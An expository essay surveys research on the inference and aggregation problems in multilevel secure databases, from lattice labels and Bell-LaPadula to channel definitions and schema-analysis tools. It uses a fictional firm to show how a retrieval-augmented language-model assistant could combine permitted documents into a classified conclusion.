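# Inference and aggregation in multilevel secure databases, and what they imply for language models that combine documents

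## Security levels, permitted records and the conclusions they allow

A multilevel secure database holds data at several levels of sensitivity and shows each user only the data they have permission to see. In the 1980s, researchers working on such systems for the United States military found that permission checks did not stop a user from combining permitted records to work out a secret. They called this the inference problem. In the closely related aggregation problem, a collection of records is more sensitive than any single record in it. Both problems matter again now that language models answer questions by fetching documents and combining their contents.

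The Acme Technology Company (ATC) is a fictional firm used as the running example in *Inference and Aggregation Issues in Secure Database Management Systems*, a survey that Ashby, Jajodia and colleagues wrote for the US National Computer Security Center in 1996. ATC does research for government agencies and commercial clients. Some of its projects use what the firm calls critical technologies, whose identities are secret. Ordinary users can read the firm's records of who works on which project and what each employee studied.

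A simplified version of the example has two levels, LOW and HIGH. Staff lists and degree records are LOW, and the name of a critical technology is HIGH. A LOW user, who may read only LOW data, looks up a project and finds eleven people on it. The user then opens each person's degree record. Seven have doctorates in infrared optics, two have doctorates in cryogenics, and the other two studied electrical engineering. From this the user can correctly guess that the technology is a cooled infrared sensor, even though no record the user can read names it.

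ATC's rules anticipate something like this. Any one degree record is open, but the collection of all employees' degrees and majors carries a higher label. (The survey labels the collection HIGH in one passage and LOW in another, where LOW is the middle of three levels; with two levels it can only be HIGH.) Ashby and colleagues ask how many records are enough to allow the inference: those of everybody on one project, ten employees, ten per cent of employees, or "all employees with blue eyes". They have no answer, and no database can enforce the rule without one.

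### Labels, clearances and the least upper bound

A classification label shows how sensitive a piece of data is. A clearance is the highest classification a user may read. The four levels used by the US military, from lowest to highest, are Unclassified, Confidential, Secret and Top Secret. A user with a Secret clearance may read data at Secret and below. *Lattice-Based Access Control Models* (Sandhu, 1993) is a standard tutorial on the mathematics behind this arrangement.

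One label dominates another if it is at least as high. When the levels form a single ranking, any two labels can be compared. Many real labels also carry categories, for projects or kinds of subject matter, and then some pairs of labels can't be ranked. Sandhu gives the example of a personnel database with one category for salaries and another for medical data. Neither label dominates the other, so permission to read the salaries does not include permission to read the medical data. He also describes a military scheme with four levels and eight categories, which allow 1,024 possible labels, of which 21 were in use.

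What label belongs on a document that draws on two others? The usual answer is the least upper bound, the lowest label that is at least as high as every label in the set. Secret material combined with Unclassified material makes a Secret document. Salary data combined with medical data needs a label with both categories. With only two levels, and ⊕ for the operation, the whole table is short:

HIGH ⊕ HIGH = HIGH
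HIGH ⊕ LOW = HIGH
LOW ⊕ LOW = LOW

Only the last line fails ATC. The least upper bound of any number of LOW labels is LOW, never HIGH. This holds for one LOW staff list and eleven LOW degree records, and for all the LOW records in the firm taken together.

The arithmetic assumes that if information may flow from A to C and from B to C, then the result of combining A and B may also flow to C. Sandhu spells out this assumption in presenting the axioms that Dorothy Denning proposed in 1976, and calls it "a reasonable requirement". It usually is, but it fails for the ATC user, who is allowed to see the staff list and the degree records but is not allowed to know what follows from the two together.

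### No reading up, no writing down

The access rules for these labels come from MITRE, a non-profit research organisation that works for the US government. Bell and LaPadula (1973) worked there, and in *Secure Computer Systems* they tried to establish mathematically when a computer could keep classified data from the wrong people. They assumed many users sharing a database, with classifications on the data and clearances for the users. They defined a compromise as unauthorised access to information, meaning access by someone without the right clearance or without a need to know.

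The model that grew out of their work has two central rules. In Sandhu's notation λ stands for a label, s for a subject (a program running on some user's behalf) and o for an object such as a file or a table:

- s may read o only if λ(s) ≥ λ(o), which amounts to "no reading up";
- s may write o only if λ(s) ≤ λ(o), which amounts to "no writing down".

The writing rule is less obvious than the reading rule, and Sandhu explains it with an example. Tom and Dick have Secret clearances, and Harry has none. Dick opens Tom's secret file in a text editor that Harry supplied, and the editor covertly makes a copy that Harry can read, even though Tom and Dick have both behaved properly. The writing rule prevents this leak because a program running at Secret cannot write to an Unclassified file. The rule restricts only programs. A Secret user may still log in at the Unclassified level and write an Unclassified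 letter, because the clearance system depends on trusting cleared people to keep secrets out of their letters.

*Secure Computer Systems* (Bell, 1974) gives another reason for the same rule, and it is more useful here. If a program has a sensitive file and a less sensitive one open together and copies material from the first into the second, the contents of the less sensitive file no longer match its recorded level, and the system can no longer control the situation accurately. The ATC user who types the name of the technology into a LOW memo has read only LOW records and written only to a LOW file, so both rules hold at every step. The memo still has HIGH contents under a LOW label, which is the mismatch Bell wanted to prevent.

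A multilevel secure database applies these rules to tables and rows. In ATC's design, each row has its own label, and a new row takes the level at which the person entering it has logged in. Such a database appealed to the armed services because they had many users with different clearances and otherwise had to keep separate copies of the same data for separate groups.

### Inference, aggregation and two neighbouring problems

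In the inference problem, a user deduces a HIGH fact from data they are allowed to read. In the aggregation problem, a collection has a higher classification than any item in it. Writers often treat the two as one problem. Ashby and colleagues separate them by treating inference as a weakness and aggregation as a policy. The data's owner chooses to classify the collection higher, often because it would allow an inference. At ATC, the user's reasoning from degrees to technology is inference, and the rule that labels the full set of degrees HIGH is aggregation. Some kinds of aggregation rule are far easier to enforce than others.

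Direct disclosure, which is simpler, means showing a user data labelled above that user's clearance. If a LOW user runs a query and gets back the row that names the technology, a label or a check is faulty, and an engineer can find the fault. The degree records involve no such fault. The LOW user has to infer the technology from them and may be wrong; Ashby and colleagues describe deduction as carrying "some level of confidence often less than 100%". Even if ATC deleted the technology's name from every table it owns, the LOW user would learn just as much from the degrees.

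Inference also differs from a covert channel, which sends information through a feature of the computer not meant for communication. In Sandhu's example, a program at Secret takes up a large share of the machine's memory. A program at Unclassified then requests memory and learns something about what the Secret program is doing from whether it gets any. Repeating this quickly lets the two programs communicate in code, and such channels can carry several million bits per second if nobody has tried to close them. A covert channel needs a sender at HIGH with access to HIGH data, but inference needs only a reader who can reason from data at LOW, which honest employees put there in the course of their jobs.

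One way to limit inference is to raise labels, for example by making degree records HIGH. In the extreme case, all data is classified HIGH and every user has a HIGH clearance. Ashby and colleagues grant that this solves the inference problem, because there is no user left from whom to keep the secret. But it also gives people clearances they should not have, and staff must then downgrade much of the organisation's output by hand. Even without going that far, each raised label takes data away from somebody who may need it. A personnel clerk at ATC, for example, presumably has to read degree records to do the job. The designer therefore has to decide how much inference to tolerate, and that depends on ATC's business as much as on its computers.

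### Who worked on the problem, and what the criteria left out

Statisticians had already faced a version of the problem in databases that release totals and averages while keeping individual answers private. Work on classified databases increased from the mid-1980s. Matthew Morgenstern at the research institute SRI International, Thomas Hinke at the defence contractor TRW and Bhavani Thuraisingham at Honeywell developed early solutions, and Thuraisingham then continued the work with colleagues at MITRE. In SeaView, a three-year project sponsored by the Air Force, SRI and Gemini Computers developed a model for a multilevel relational database. The timing makes sense because a database that serves LOW and HIGH users from one store, with a query language, lets a LOW user compare permitted records much faster than anyone could with filing cabinets. The 1996 survey brought this research together.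 Two MITRE researchers wrote its first version, and three people at the firm Arca Systems wrote the final one.

Makers of secure databases were never required to do any of this. The US government graded products against its Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, and in 1991 the National Computer Security Center published an interpretation of those criteria for databases. Neither document has a requirement that directly addresses inference or aggregation. Ashby and colleagues defend the omission, arguing that both problems depend on the data and on what it means to a particular organisation, so the evaluation of a product is the wrong place to look for them. The security core of a system graded A1, the top grade, is therefore "just as effective (or ineffective)" against these weaknesses as that of a system graded B1, the lowest grade that enforces labels. The argument is sound for product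 testing, but it left the problem to the developers, purchasing agencies and accrediting officials responsible for each installation.

### An assistant that reads only permitted documents

In 1996, Ashby and colleagues noted in passing that researchers in the neighbouring field of artificial intelligence were trying to do what database security tries to prevent, which is to infer new facts from existing knowledge. Today an employee may ask about the firm's own files using a retrieval-augmented assistant, a language model that answers from documents fetched for each question.

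In a common design, software first splits the organisation's documents into passages. It computes an embedding for each passage, which is a list of numbers that is similar for passages with similar meanings. When a user asks a question, the software computes an embedding for the question and selects the passages with the nearest embeddings, often using a keyword search as well. A permission check removes any passage from a document that the user may not open. The remaining passages go into the model's input with the question, and the model generates an answer from them. Some assistants repeat this process several times, with the model writing a search query and using the retrieved passages to write the next one. For example, the model can find eleven names in a staff list and then use them to retrieve eleven degree records.

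Suppose the LOW user at ATC asks such an assistant which technology the project uses. No permitted document contains the answer. The assistant fetches the staff list and then the degree records, all of which the user could have opened without it, and replies that the project is probably developing a cooled infrared sensor. This is an example of synthesis, in which an assistant combines several permitted documents into a conclusion that none of them states.

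The older categories do not fit this case well. To the user, it resembles direct disclosure, because the HIGH fact is on the screen and the user has deduced nothing. But every document used for the answer passed the permission check, and the least upper bound of their labels is LOW. In the Bell–LaPadula model, the assistant is a subject, a program running on behalf of a LOW user. It has followed both of the model's rules, which limit what a program may read and where it may write, but not what it may infer.

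Somebody at ATC decided that LOW users may read staff lists, and somebody else, perhaps in another department, decided the same about degree records. Neither considered the conclusion the assistant has just drawn, and whoever classified the technology's name as HIGH would have refused to release it. When a person using a database drew the conclusion, one could at least attribute it to that person, but here the firm's own software drew it on request, from material that different people released for different reasons. It is unclear who, if anyone, authorised the conclusion.

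## How an inference channel is defined and measured

Whether ATC has an inference problem depends on how an inference channel is defined, and researchers proposed several definitions in the 1980s and early 1990s. Under the earliest, a channel either exists or it doesn't. Later definitions account for users who have narrowed down the possibilities or made a good guess, which is closer to what happens at ATC.

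### What the user knows and what follows from the data

Dorothy Denning's 1986 definition, as Ashby and colleagues present it, divides the items in a database into two sets for a given user. VISIBLE contains the items the user may read, and INVISIBLE contains the rest. A third set, KNOWN, contains what the user knows, from earlier queries or from outside the system. There is an inference problem if KNOWN and INVISIBLE share any item. For the LOW user at ATC, the name of the technology is in INVISIBLE, and once the user has worked it out, it is also in KNOWN.

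The definition covers only what a user ends up knowing, so it doesn't distinguish a user who deduced the technology's name from degree records from one who heard it from a colleague. It also sorts only the data that ATC stores. If ATC deleted the name from its tables, the name would no longer be in INVISIBLE, and the inference would no longer count as a problem under the definition.

Two years earlier, Goguen and Meseguer (1984), in *Unwinding and Inference Control*, had started from the data instead. They wrote x → y when y can be inferred from x. A set is inferentially closed if it contains everything that can be inferred from its members. For a level L, let E(L) be the set of all responses the system could give at L or below. There is an inference problem if E(L) is not closed.

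At ATC, E(LOW) contains the staff lists and degree records but not the name of the technology. If the name follows from them, the set is not closed. ATC can close it by releasing the name, which defeats the purpose of keeping it secret, or by withdrawing enough records that the name no longer follows. The test doesn't require anyone to have drawn the inference, so ATC could in principle run it before giving any user access.

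The result depends on what it means for one item to follow from another. Goguen and Meseguer required only that every item follow from itself, and that if y follows from x and z follows from y, then z follows from x. They suggested several sources of rules, including formal logic and statistics, without choosing one. With most interesting sets of rules, a program that checks whether a secret follows may never finish. Chen (2005), in *The Inference Problem in Multilevel Secure Databases*, points out that they also did not consider information from outside the database or how difficult an inference is to draw.

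Whether ATC has a problem depends on what the arrow means. The degree records do not prove that the project is building a cooled infrared sensor, so if the arrow means strict proof, E(LOW) may well be closed and ATC has no problem. But hardly any useful set of records is closed if the arrow means any reason to suspect something.

### Measuring an inference in bits

One kind of definition counts an inference only when it removes all doubt. Thuraisingham (1987), in *Security Checking in Relational Database Management Systems Augmented with Inference Engines*, describes an earlier definition of this kind and objects that it lacks a suitable formal account of uncertainty. It is also too lenient, because it doesn't count an inference when a user narrows eight candidates to two.

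Denning and Morgenstern took their account of uncertainty from information theory, which measures it in bits. One bit is the uncertainty between two equally likely possibilities, and each doubling of the number of possibilities adds another. If the possibilities are not equally likely, the uncertainty is H(y) = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each possible value of y. Write H_x(y) for the uncertainty about y that remains once the user knows x. The measure is then the share of the original uncertainty that x removes:

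INFER(x → y) = (H(y) − H_x(y)) / H(y)

A value of 0 means that x reveals nothing about y, and a value of 1 means that x settles it.

Suppose a LOW user knows that ATC works on eight critical technologies and thinks each equally likely for a given project. That is 3 bits of uncertainty. The project's staff list rules out all but two, still equally likely, which leaves 1 bit. INFER is (3 − 1)/3, or 2/3. If the user then reads the degree records and becomes 90 per cent sure of one of the two, about 0.47 bits remain and INFER rises to 0.84. (Strictly, H_x(y) is an average over everything x might have turned out to be, so one particular staff list can reveal more or less than the figure suggests.)

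INFER measures disclosure as a share of what the user did not know at the start, which makes it awkward as a safety limit. If there were 64 possible technologies instead of eight, a staff list that narrowed them to two would score 5/6, but the user would still have only an even chance of guessing right, the same as with eight.

Denning and Morgenstern pointed out two serious defects themselves. It is difficult, and perhaps impossible, to determine H_x(y). At ATC somebody would have to list the candidate technologies and say how likely each one seemed to a particular user before and after reading the staff list. The formula also has no term for the work an inference takes. Their example was a cipher. With few exceptions, anyone who holds an encrypted message can recover the original by trying every possible key, so the ciphertext leaves no uncertainty in principle: H_x(y) = 0 and INFER = 1.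 In practice nobody has time to try all the keys. (Ashby and colleagues and Chen both print H_x(y) = 1 for this case, which must be a slip, because it would leave uncertainty where the example needs none.)

### Forward from the data, backward from the secret

Morgenstern used INFER to work out how far inference could spread from a given body of data, which he called the core. The core can include entities such as employees, their attributes, the relationships between them and the constraints on them. Its sphere of influence is everything a user can infer by reasoning forward from it. In Chen's account, a designer picks a threshold ε, and y falls inside the sphere if INFER(x → y) > ε for some x in the core. The system is safe if, for every level, the sphere of the data at or below that level contains nothing from a higher level or from one that cannot be ranked against it.

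With a threshold, each step in a chain of reasoning may pass when the whole chain does not. In Chen's example, knowing where somebody lives reduces the uncertainty about who they are, and knowing that this person works on a project reduces the uncertainty about the project. But knowing only the street where some member of the project lives reduces the uncertainty about the project rather little. The arrow therefore no longer meets Goguen and Meseguer's condition that it be transitive.

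Weak evidence can also add up, and overlooking this is the more worrying error for ATC. A reader can infer little about a project from one employee's doctorate in infrared optics, but a great deal from seven on the same staff list. Each of the eleven degree records could fall below ε while all eleven together far exceed it. To catch this, the designer has to let x be any combination of records, and eleven records have 2,047 combinations.

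Morgenstern's definition of an inference channel starts from a secret and works backward to all the information that contributes to inferring it. A channel exists if the part of this information classified below the secret, or at a level that cannot be ranked against the secret's, allows an inference about the secret. At ATC, the search might start from the name of a technology and lead to the skills it needs, then to the degrees that provide those skills, and finally to the staff lists. Working backward suits a firm with a few critical technologies and thousands of projects, but forward reasoning can reveal a damaging conclusion that nobody had thought to protect, provided somebody recognises it as damaging.

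The threshold approach did not become a working tool. Thomas Garvey, Teresa Lunt and Mark Stickel of SRI called it theoretically appealing but "impractical to implement" in a 1991 workshop paper, published in Burns (1993), *Research Directions in Database Security IV*. They proposed sorting channels by the kind of reasoning a user would need to make the inference.

### Deductive, abductive and probabilistic channels

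A deductive channel exists when the LOW data in the database is enough to formally prove the HIGH fact. Suppose one LOW table at ATC matches each project to a test rig, another matches each rig to a technology, and a stored rule lets each project use only rigs for its own technology. A LOW user who joins the two tables can then deduce the name of each project's technology with certainty.

Garvey, Lunt, Stickel and Xiaolei Qian refined this in a 1992 paper for the database security conference of the International Federation for Information Processing (IFIP). If a company president's salary of $2,000,000 is secret, the fact that it exceeds $50,000 follows from the secret, but anyone could reasonably conclude that from public information. They therefore counted a violation only when a user could derive a fact that the database explicitly protects. This works for the salary, but at ATC it would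 allow a user to prove that the technology is one of two, because only the technology's name is protected, even though that proof removes two thirds of the uncertainty on the earlier figures.

They expected deductive channels to be fairly rare and easy to discover. Abductive and probabilistic channels would be more common and harder to find.

An abductive channel exists when the proof has a gap that a plausible assumption would fill. Abduction is reasoning from an observation to a possible explanation, as when wet grass suggests rain, though a sprinkler could also have wet it. The ATC user's guess from the degree records needs at least two assumptions that no ATC table contains: that ATC chose these people for what they studied, and that the cryogenics is there to cool the optics.

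In an example from the paper in Burns's collection, the missing information is even more ordinary. A designer tries to hide who earns what by putting names in one open table, salaries in another, and the links between them in a secret table. Then somebody adds each employee's start date to the salary table. Colleagues often know when a person joined the firm. If nobody else started on that date, anyone who knows the date can find that person's salary.

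Chen illustrates abduction with a story told by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, who joined the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme to build an atomic bomb. When Ulam learned that he was going to New Mexico, he borrowed a guidebook to the state from his library. The slip at the back listed the names of colleagues who had been disappearing to secret war jobs, and so he found out where they had gone. Chen observes that Ulam was looking for the best explanation of why they had borrowed the book, and that he knew which book to open only because he already knew his own destination. Otherwise, he might have had to look through every guidebook in the library.

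A probabilistic channel exists when a user can estimate from LOW data how likely the HIGH fact is, and the likelihood exceeds an acceptable limit. If nine of ATC's last ten projects with this mix of staff involved cooled sensors, a LOW user might put the chance that the next one will at around 90 per cent. Garvey, Lunt and Stickel's own example is an aircraft with a secret destination. Its range, payload and departure airfield are LOW, and together they rule out most airports. Facts about which of the remaining airports can handle the aircraft rule out more.

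The SRI papers differ somewhat on what the probability measures. In 1991 it was largely the chance that a user would know the facts needed to complete the proof, while in 1992 it was the chance that the HIGH fact was true, given what one could estimate about the LOW data. At ATC, nearly every engineer may know that some infrared detectors need cooling, so the first probability would be high. The second would be low, because two cryogenics specialists on a project are weak evidence that it is building such a detector.

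Such numbers are hard to obtain in either case. Garvey, Lunt and Stickel preferred a theory of evidence that lets an analyst assign belief to a set of possibilities as a whole. The analyst could then say that the aircraft was going to one of several airports without inventing a probability for each.

They also tried to measure how difficult an inference is to draw, which INFER leaves out. Their theorem-proving program gave a weight to every proof step and every assumption. If assumptions have high weights, the program looks for longer proofs with fewer of them; if their weights are infinite, only deductive proofs remain. A high total suggests that a LOW user would struggle to draw the inference, and one might argue that the secret is then safe enough. But somebody still has to set the weights, and they suggest basing them on how likely a user is to know each assumed fact, which again requires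 estimating what another person knows.

People also reason in ways that are difficult to write as a proof. Ashby and colleagues reproduce a catalogue of inference strategies that Ford compiled in 1990. Applied to ATC, it might run as follows:

- **Deductive reasoning:** a user applies definite rules to the staff and rig tables. Ford also put probabilistic and fuzzy logic under this heading.
- **Inductive reasoning:** several past projects with cryogenics staff built sensors, so the user supposes that such projects generally do.
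- **Analogical reasoning:** a new project resembles a published one, so it probably uses similar technology.
- **Heuristic reasoning:** as a rule of thumb, a project with this many doctorates is doing something sensitive.
- **Semantic association:** the user connects a client with a project from what is known about each of them.
- **Inferred existence:** a travel claim for "Project 40" shows that there is a Project 40.
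- **Statistical inference:** a team's average pay before and after someone joins reveals the newcomer's salary, if nobody else's has changed.

A designer can write down the rules for the rig tables and have a program search for deductive channels. But analogies and rules of thumb differ between readers, so a database with no deductive channels may still let a knowledgeable reader infer classified information.

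### Which definition fits a model's synthesis

When the assistant at ATC replies that the project is probably developing a cooled infrared sensor, it uses an abductive channel, and the "probably" makes the channel probabilistic too. The retrieved documents do not include the fact that some infrared detectors need cooling, but the model can supply it from its training data. The model also assumes that ATC assigns people to projects according to their degrees, and the answer need not mention either point. A search for deductive channels would miss this one, because ATC's files alone do not prove the conclusion.

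The yes-or-no definitions fit language models less well. Under Denning's partition, the problem appears only once the user has the right name, so the same risky behaviour counts only when the model guesses correctly. The closure test needs a stable rule for what follows from what, but a language model may draw a conclusion under one wording of a question and miss it under another.

INFER may be easier to apply to a model than it was to a person. ATC could give the assistant the eight candidate technologies and ask it many times which one the project uses, first without the staff list and then with it. From the spread of answers, ATC could estimate H(y) and H_x(y). These estimates would describe the model's uncertainty, but a LOW user who already suspected that the technology was a sensor would have a different initial uncertainty. The model could also be confident in a wrong answer.

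The costs in the SRI approach would need the most revision. They were meant to reflect how hard it would be for a LOW user to find the records, understand the relevant physics and combine the two. An assistant can do all of this in response to one question. In 1991, a designer might have left a channel open because using it took many steps and some specialist knowledge. That channel could now be among the easiest to use.

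## Finding inference channels in a database design

A designer can look for some inference channels before the database holds any records. The design of a database, called its schema, lists the tables, their columns and the keys that link one table to another. A program can search the schema for routes from LOW data to a HIGH fact. Most of the tools researchers built for this in the late 1980s and 1990s search for one pattern, called a second path.

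### Two routes between the same two items

At ATC, the names of clients are LOW and so are ordinary projects, but which client sponsors which project is HIGH. Ashby and colleagues show the usual design for such a rule. The designer leaves the client out of the projects table and puts the link in a separate HIGH table. Suppose the accounts department later adds a table of invoices:

| Table | Label | Columns |
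|---|---|---|
| Projects | LOW | project number, title |
| Clients | LOW | client number, name |
| Sponsors | HIGH | project number, client number |
| Invoices | LOW | invoice number, project number, client number, amount |

Second-path analysis treats this design as a graph:

1. Draw projects, clients and invoices as nodes, and draw a link wherever two of them share a key. The sponsors table contains only a pair of keys, so it becomes a link between projects and clients.
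2. Give each link the label of the table that provides it.
3. Pick two nodes joined by a HIGH link, here projects and clients.
4. Search for a chain of LOW links that joins the same two nodes.

The search finds projects–invoices–clients. A LOW user who joins those three tables gets the sponsor of every project that ATC has billed for.

Leonard Binns of the US Department of Defense defined the pattern formally in the 1992 IFIP proceedings. The level of a path is the least upper bound of the labels along it. A design has a potential inference channel if two paths between the same items have different levels. At ATC, one path is HIGH and the other is LOW ⊕ LOW, which is LOW. The program only has to find the path, so nobody has to write down how a user would reason from invoices to sponsors. Hinke, who developed the search at TRW, considered this one of its most important results.

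Catherine Meadows's Basic Security Principle, which Ashby and colleagues present as the ideal, would have prevented this channel. It requires the label on a data item to be at least as high as the labels on all the data that affect it. The client number on an invoice depends on the project's sponsor, which is HIGH, so that column should be HIGH too. But a large database has too many such dependencies for anyone to anticipate them all.

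Deleting the sponsors table would not stop the inference. Binns argued that it would only hide the problem from the search, which would no longer have a HIGH link to compare with the invoices.

Binns's method also depends on an assumption about why a designer chose a label. In his example, a classified table gives each employee's pay grade, and another table gives the salary for each grade. Two unclassified tables give each employee's job and the minimum grade for each job, so a user can still work out an employee's minimum salary. Under a definition by another researcher, T. Y. Lin, this is not an inference problem, because employees, salaries and every table the user needs are unclassified. Binns assumed that the designer had classified the grades to protect the link between employees and salaries. That is plausible, but the grades might be secret for some other reason, so he wanted people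 to be able to overrule the program.

A large schema can also contain more paths than anyone could review. Binns suggested ignoring paths above a certain length and paths that a user would probably fail to complete. He reasoned that people are less likely to notice a long path, even if every step along it is certain.

### DISSECT and what it needs from the designer

Garvey, Lunt, Qian and Stickel at SRI built a prototype called DISSECT (Database Inference System Security Tool). It takes table definitions, with their labels and keys, in the query language of the SeaView database. It then draws the design as a graph and highlights suspicious paths.

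Their example in the IFIP proceedings concerns military flights. One table gives each flight's number, departure time and destination, and another gives its number and mission. Both are Unclassified, but the designer wants to hide the mission of any flight with a known time and destination. DISSECT highlights the join on flight number, and the designer raises the mission table to Secret. But a third table lists each flight's cargo, and someone may be able to guess the mission from the cargo. The schema doesn't record this relationship between cargo and mission, so DISSECT was meant to prompt the designer for such relationships, add them to the graph and search again.

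ATC's degree records need the same treatment. A designer could add a link from degrees to technologies, and the program would then find the path from projects to staff to degrees to technologies. But a designer who thinks of adding that link has already noticed most of the problem. The program helps mainly by combining the link with others that the designer had not connected to it. It also can't prompt the designer about every pair of columns. A schema with 200 columns has 19,900 pairs, and the SRI researchers accepted that asking about all of them would take far too long.

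The finished prototype, which Ashby and colleagues describe, finds two kinds of channel. A compositional channel, such as the route through ATC's invoices, runs through foreign keys, which are columns that hold the key of another table. A type-overlap channel runs through columns that the designer has declared to hold the same kind of value, even though neither refers to the other. Suppose ATC's projects table lists the site of each project's field tests, and the clients table lists each client's sites. If both columns have the type "site", a user can match them and may discover who the project's client is.

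A person still has to decide whether the two paths mean the same thing. An invoice names the client who pays for the project, which is the information the sponsors table hides. The company that owns a test site, however, may be only a landlord that rents to anyone. DISSECT can report both paths, but it cannot detect this difference from the keys.

### When one column fixes another

Some channels don't need a chain of tables. *Controlling FD and MVD Inferences in Multilevel Relational Database Systems* (Su and Ozsoyoglu, 1991) gives the example of a company where everybody of the same rank earns the same salary. Rank determines salary, a relationship called a functional dependency and written rank → salary. If rank is classified LOW and salary is classified HIGH, an employee with LOW clearance who knows their own rank and salary can infer the salary of everyone else at that rank. With a list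 of what each rank earns, the employee could infer everybody's salary.

To close the channel, the designer adjusts the labels so that, for each dependency X → Y, at least one column in X has a label at least as high as that of every column in Y. In this example, rank becomes HIGH. Su and Ozsoyoglu proved that if every dependency on the designer's list meets this condition, no dependency that follows from the list opens a channel either. The designer therefore doesn't have to check the dependencies that follow, whose number can grow exponentially with the length of the list.

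The condition prevents only exact inferences. In another of their examples, a student's grades in all courses determine the student's average. If the average is HIGH, raising one grade's label to HIGH is enough to satisfy the condition. But with forty equally weighted courses graded from 0 to 4, the hidden grade can change the average by at most 0.1, so a LOW user can still work out the average almost exactly.

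The data may also contain dependencies that could not be declared in the schema. *Inference Detection in Database Systems*, a project description from the University of California, Davis, points out that job title does not determine salary in general, because vice-presidents may earn different amounts. Job title may well determine salary for lower-ranking jobs, but a program that reads only the schema cannot discover this.

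### Starting from a named secret

Hinke later worked with Harry Delugach at the University of Alabama in Huntsville to develop a model called AERIE (Activities, Entities and Relationships' Inference Effects). In their IFIP paper, the search starts from a list of secrets instead of the labels in a schema. A security officer names each fact to protect, such as the existence of a piece of equipment, an activity, or a connection between the two. A program then works backward from each fact to check whether someone could infer it from the database and some stored background knowledge.

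In their example, a heavy-equipment manufacturer's database must not reveal the existence of a construction project. The background knowledge includes the facts that construction involves digging, carrying and pushing, that buckets dig and loaders carry or push, and that a backhoe has a bucket and a loader. The program works backward from construction to backhoes. If the database contains an order for a backhoe from Bridgeport, California, the program infers that a construction project exists in Bridgeport. Second-path analysis would miss this inference because no table mentions construction.

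It is hard to know how much evidence is enough. A construction project has a location, but a location in the database doesn't show that there is a project, because other things have locations too. Hinke and Delugach therefore looked for evidence of digging, carrying or pushing. Even so, the conclusion about Bridgeport is weak, because the buyer might be a farmer or an equipment dealer.

AERIE suits ATC's problem better than a search for second paths because it could work backward from a critical technology to the degree records, as in Morgenstern's definition of a channel. Somebody would first have to enter what each technology requires. If the search found nothing, ATC still could not be sure it was safe. Hinke and Delugach acknowledged that a failed search might mean the inference was impossible, but that it might also mean the program needed more time or a better program would have succeeded.

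Merlin, the detection tool that the project built to test AERIE's algorithms, did much less. It used functional dependencies to look for second paths in a schema. Hinke, Delugach and Chandrasekhar (1995) described a fast algorithm for this, adapted from a test that designers use to check that they can split a table and rejoin the parts without creating false rows. The algorithm detects that a second path exists without tracing it, and on schemas of 33 to 48 tables it was 10 to 14 times faster than a conventional search. But to break the path, a designer has to know which links are on it, and the AERIE team still planned to combine detection with path-finding.

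Ashby and colleagues report that Merlin was known to miss legitimate inferences. They don't list them, but the team's plans to go beyond functional dependencies and to examine stored data as well as the schema show where the gaps were. Hinke and Delugach had themselves described an inference that depends on the order in which rows are printed, which no schema records. In their example, a university posts grades by student number to keep them private but sorts the list by surname, so anyone with an alphabetical class list can match names to grades.

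### Choosing what to upgrade

Once a program has found a second path, the designer can break it by raising any one of its links to HIGH. With several paths, the choice is harder. Suppose ATC also has LOW timesheets, each of which names a project and the invoice that charges for the hours. There are now two LOW routes from projects to clients, one through invoices alone and one through timesheets and then invoices. The designer gives each link a cost that reflects how much LOW users would miss it:

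| Link to raise | Cost | Breaks the invoice route | Breaks the timesheet route |
|---|---|---|---|
| project–invoice | 3 | yes | no |
| timesheet–invoice | 3 | no | yes |
| invoice–client | 5 | yes | yes |
| project–timesheet | 9 | no | yes |

A designer who deals with one route at a time raises the two links rated 3 each, for a total of 6. Raising the invoice–client link alone breaks both routes for a total of 5.

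DISSECT let the user set such costs and could then choose the upgrades automatically. *Elimination of inference channels by optimal upgrading* (Stickel, 1994) showed how to find the upgrades with the lowest total cost. In effect, each channel becomes a logical condition that at least one of its links must be HIGH. The Davis–Putnam procedure, an existing theorem-proving method, searches for labels that satisfy all the conditions, and Stickel extended it to minimize the total cost.

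Anyone can do this by hand with two routes, but the general problem is hard. Su and Ozsoyoglu gave each column a weight for its usefulness at each level and defined information loss as the drop in total weight. They proved that finding labels that close every functional-dependency channel with the least loss is NP-complete. People can check a proposed answer to such a problem quickly, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. The proof uses the hitting set problem, which involves choosing the fewest items that include at least one from each of several overlapping sets. Each of ATC's routes is such a set, and its links are the items.

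A designer can close every channel by labeling everything HIGH, but it is harder to close them while keeping as much as possible at LOW. Su and Ozsoyoglu's algorithm is guaranteed to find the best labeling because it considers every way of picking one column from the left-hand side of each relevant dependency. Twenty dependencies with three columns each give about 3.5 billion combinations, although the algorithm abandons many of them early. Su and Ozsoyoglu used it anyway because they assumed that most applications have few dependencies. That may be true of one department's database, but it is less likely to be true of a whole firm's.

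Dawson, De Capitani di Vimercati and colleagues, in *Minimal Data Upgrading to Prevent Inference and Association Attacks*, avoided the difficulty by seeking only a set of labels in which no label could be lowered without violating a constraint. Their algorithm finds one in time that grows at most with the square of the size of the problem. At ATC, it could return the pair of upgrades that costs 6, since undoing either one would reopen a route. Dawson and colleagues also doubted that costs were worth optimising, because it is hard to know what costs would produce the labels one wants. ATC, for instance, would struggle to explain why hiding an invoice's client should cost 5 and not 7.

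### What an upgrade costs

If the invoice–client link is reclassified as HIGH, an accounts clerk with LOW clearance can no longer see where to send the bill. Chen observes that repairs made during design often classify more data than necessary. Binns worried that a strict policy would lead users to abandon security for convenience, so he accepted leaving some channels in place and monitoring them while the database was in use.

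Some data is beyond the designer's control. Ashby and colleagues note that it may already be public, or that the law or national policy may require its release. If a client publishes its payments to ATC with the invoice numbers, labelling the invoice–client link HIGH inside ATC doesn't hide that link from anyone who reads the published payments. Dawson and colleagues let designers specify that certain data must stay visible. But if every link in a chain must stay visible, no choice of labels can break the chain.

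Binns also warned that an upgrade may open what Ashby and colleagues call "apparently new" channels. If ATC raises only the project–invoice link, that link becomes a HIGH fact, and the LOW timesheets give a second path to it. The timesheets were already part of a longer route from projects to clients. A complete search would have found that route at the start, but one limited to short paths might have missed it. The SRI researchers wanted designers to run DISSECT again after every repair.

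An upgrade can also reveal information when a LOW user sees it happen. At the 1991 workshop whose papers Burns collected, participants discussed software that raises labels automatically as people enter data. A LOW user who notices which entries disappear can work out the rule, which may itself be secret. Their example was that all flights to Baghdad are Top Secret.

### From a schema to a folder of documents

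Second-path analysis depends on a designed schema that seldom changes. The schema identifies each project by one number, declares which columns refer to which tables, and gives every row of a table the same meaning, so if one row of the invoices table connects a project to the client who pays for it, every row does.

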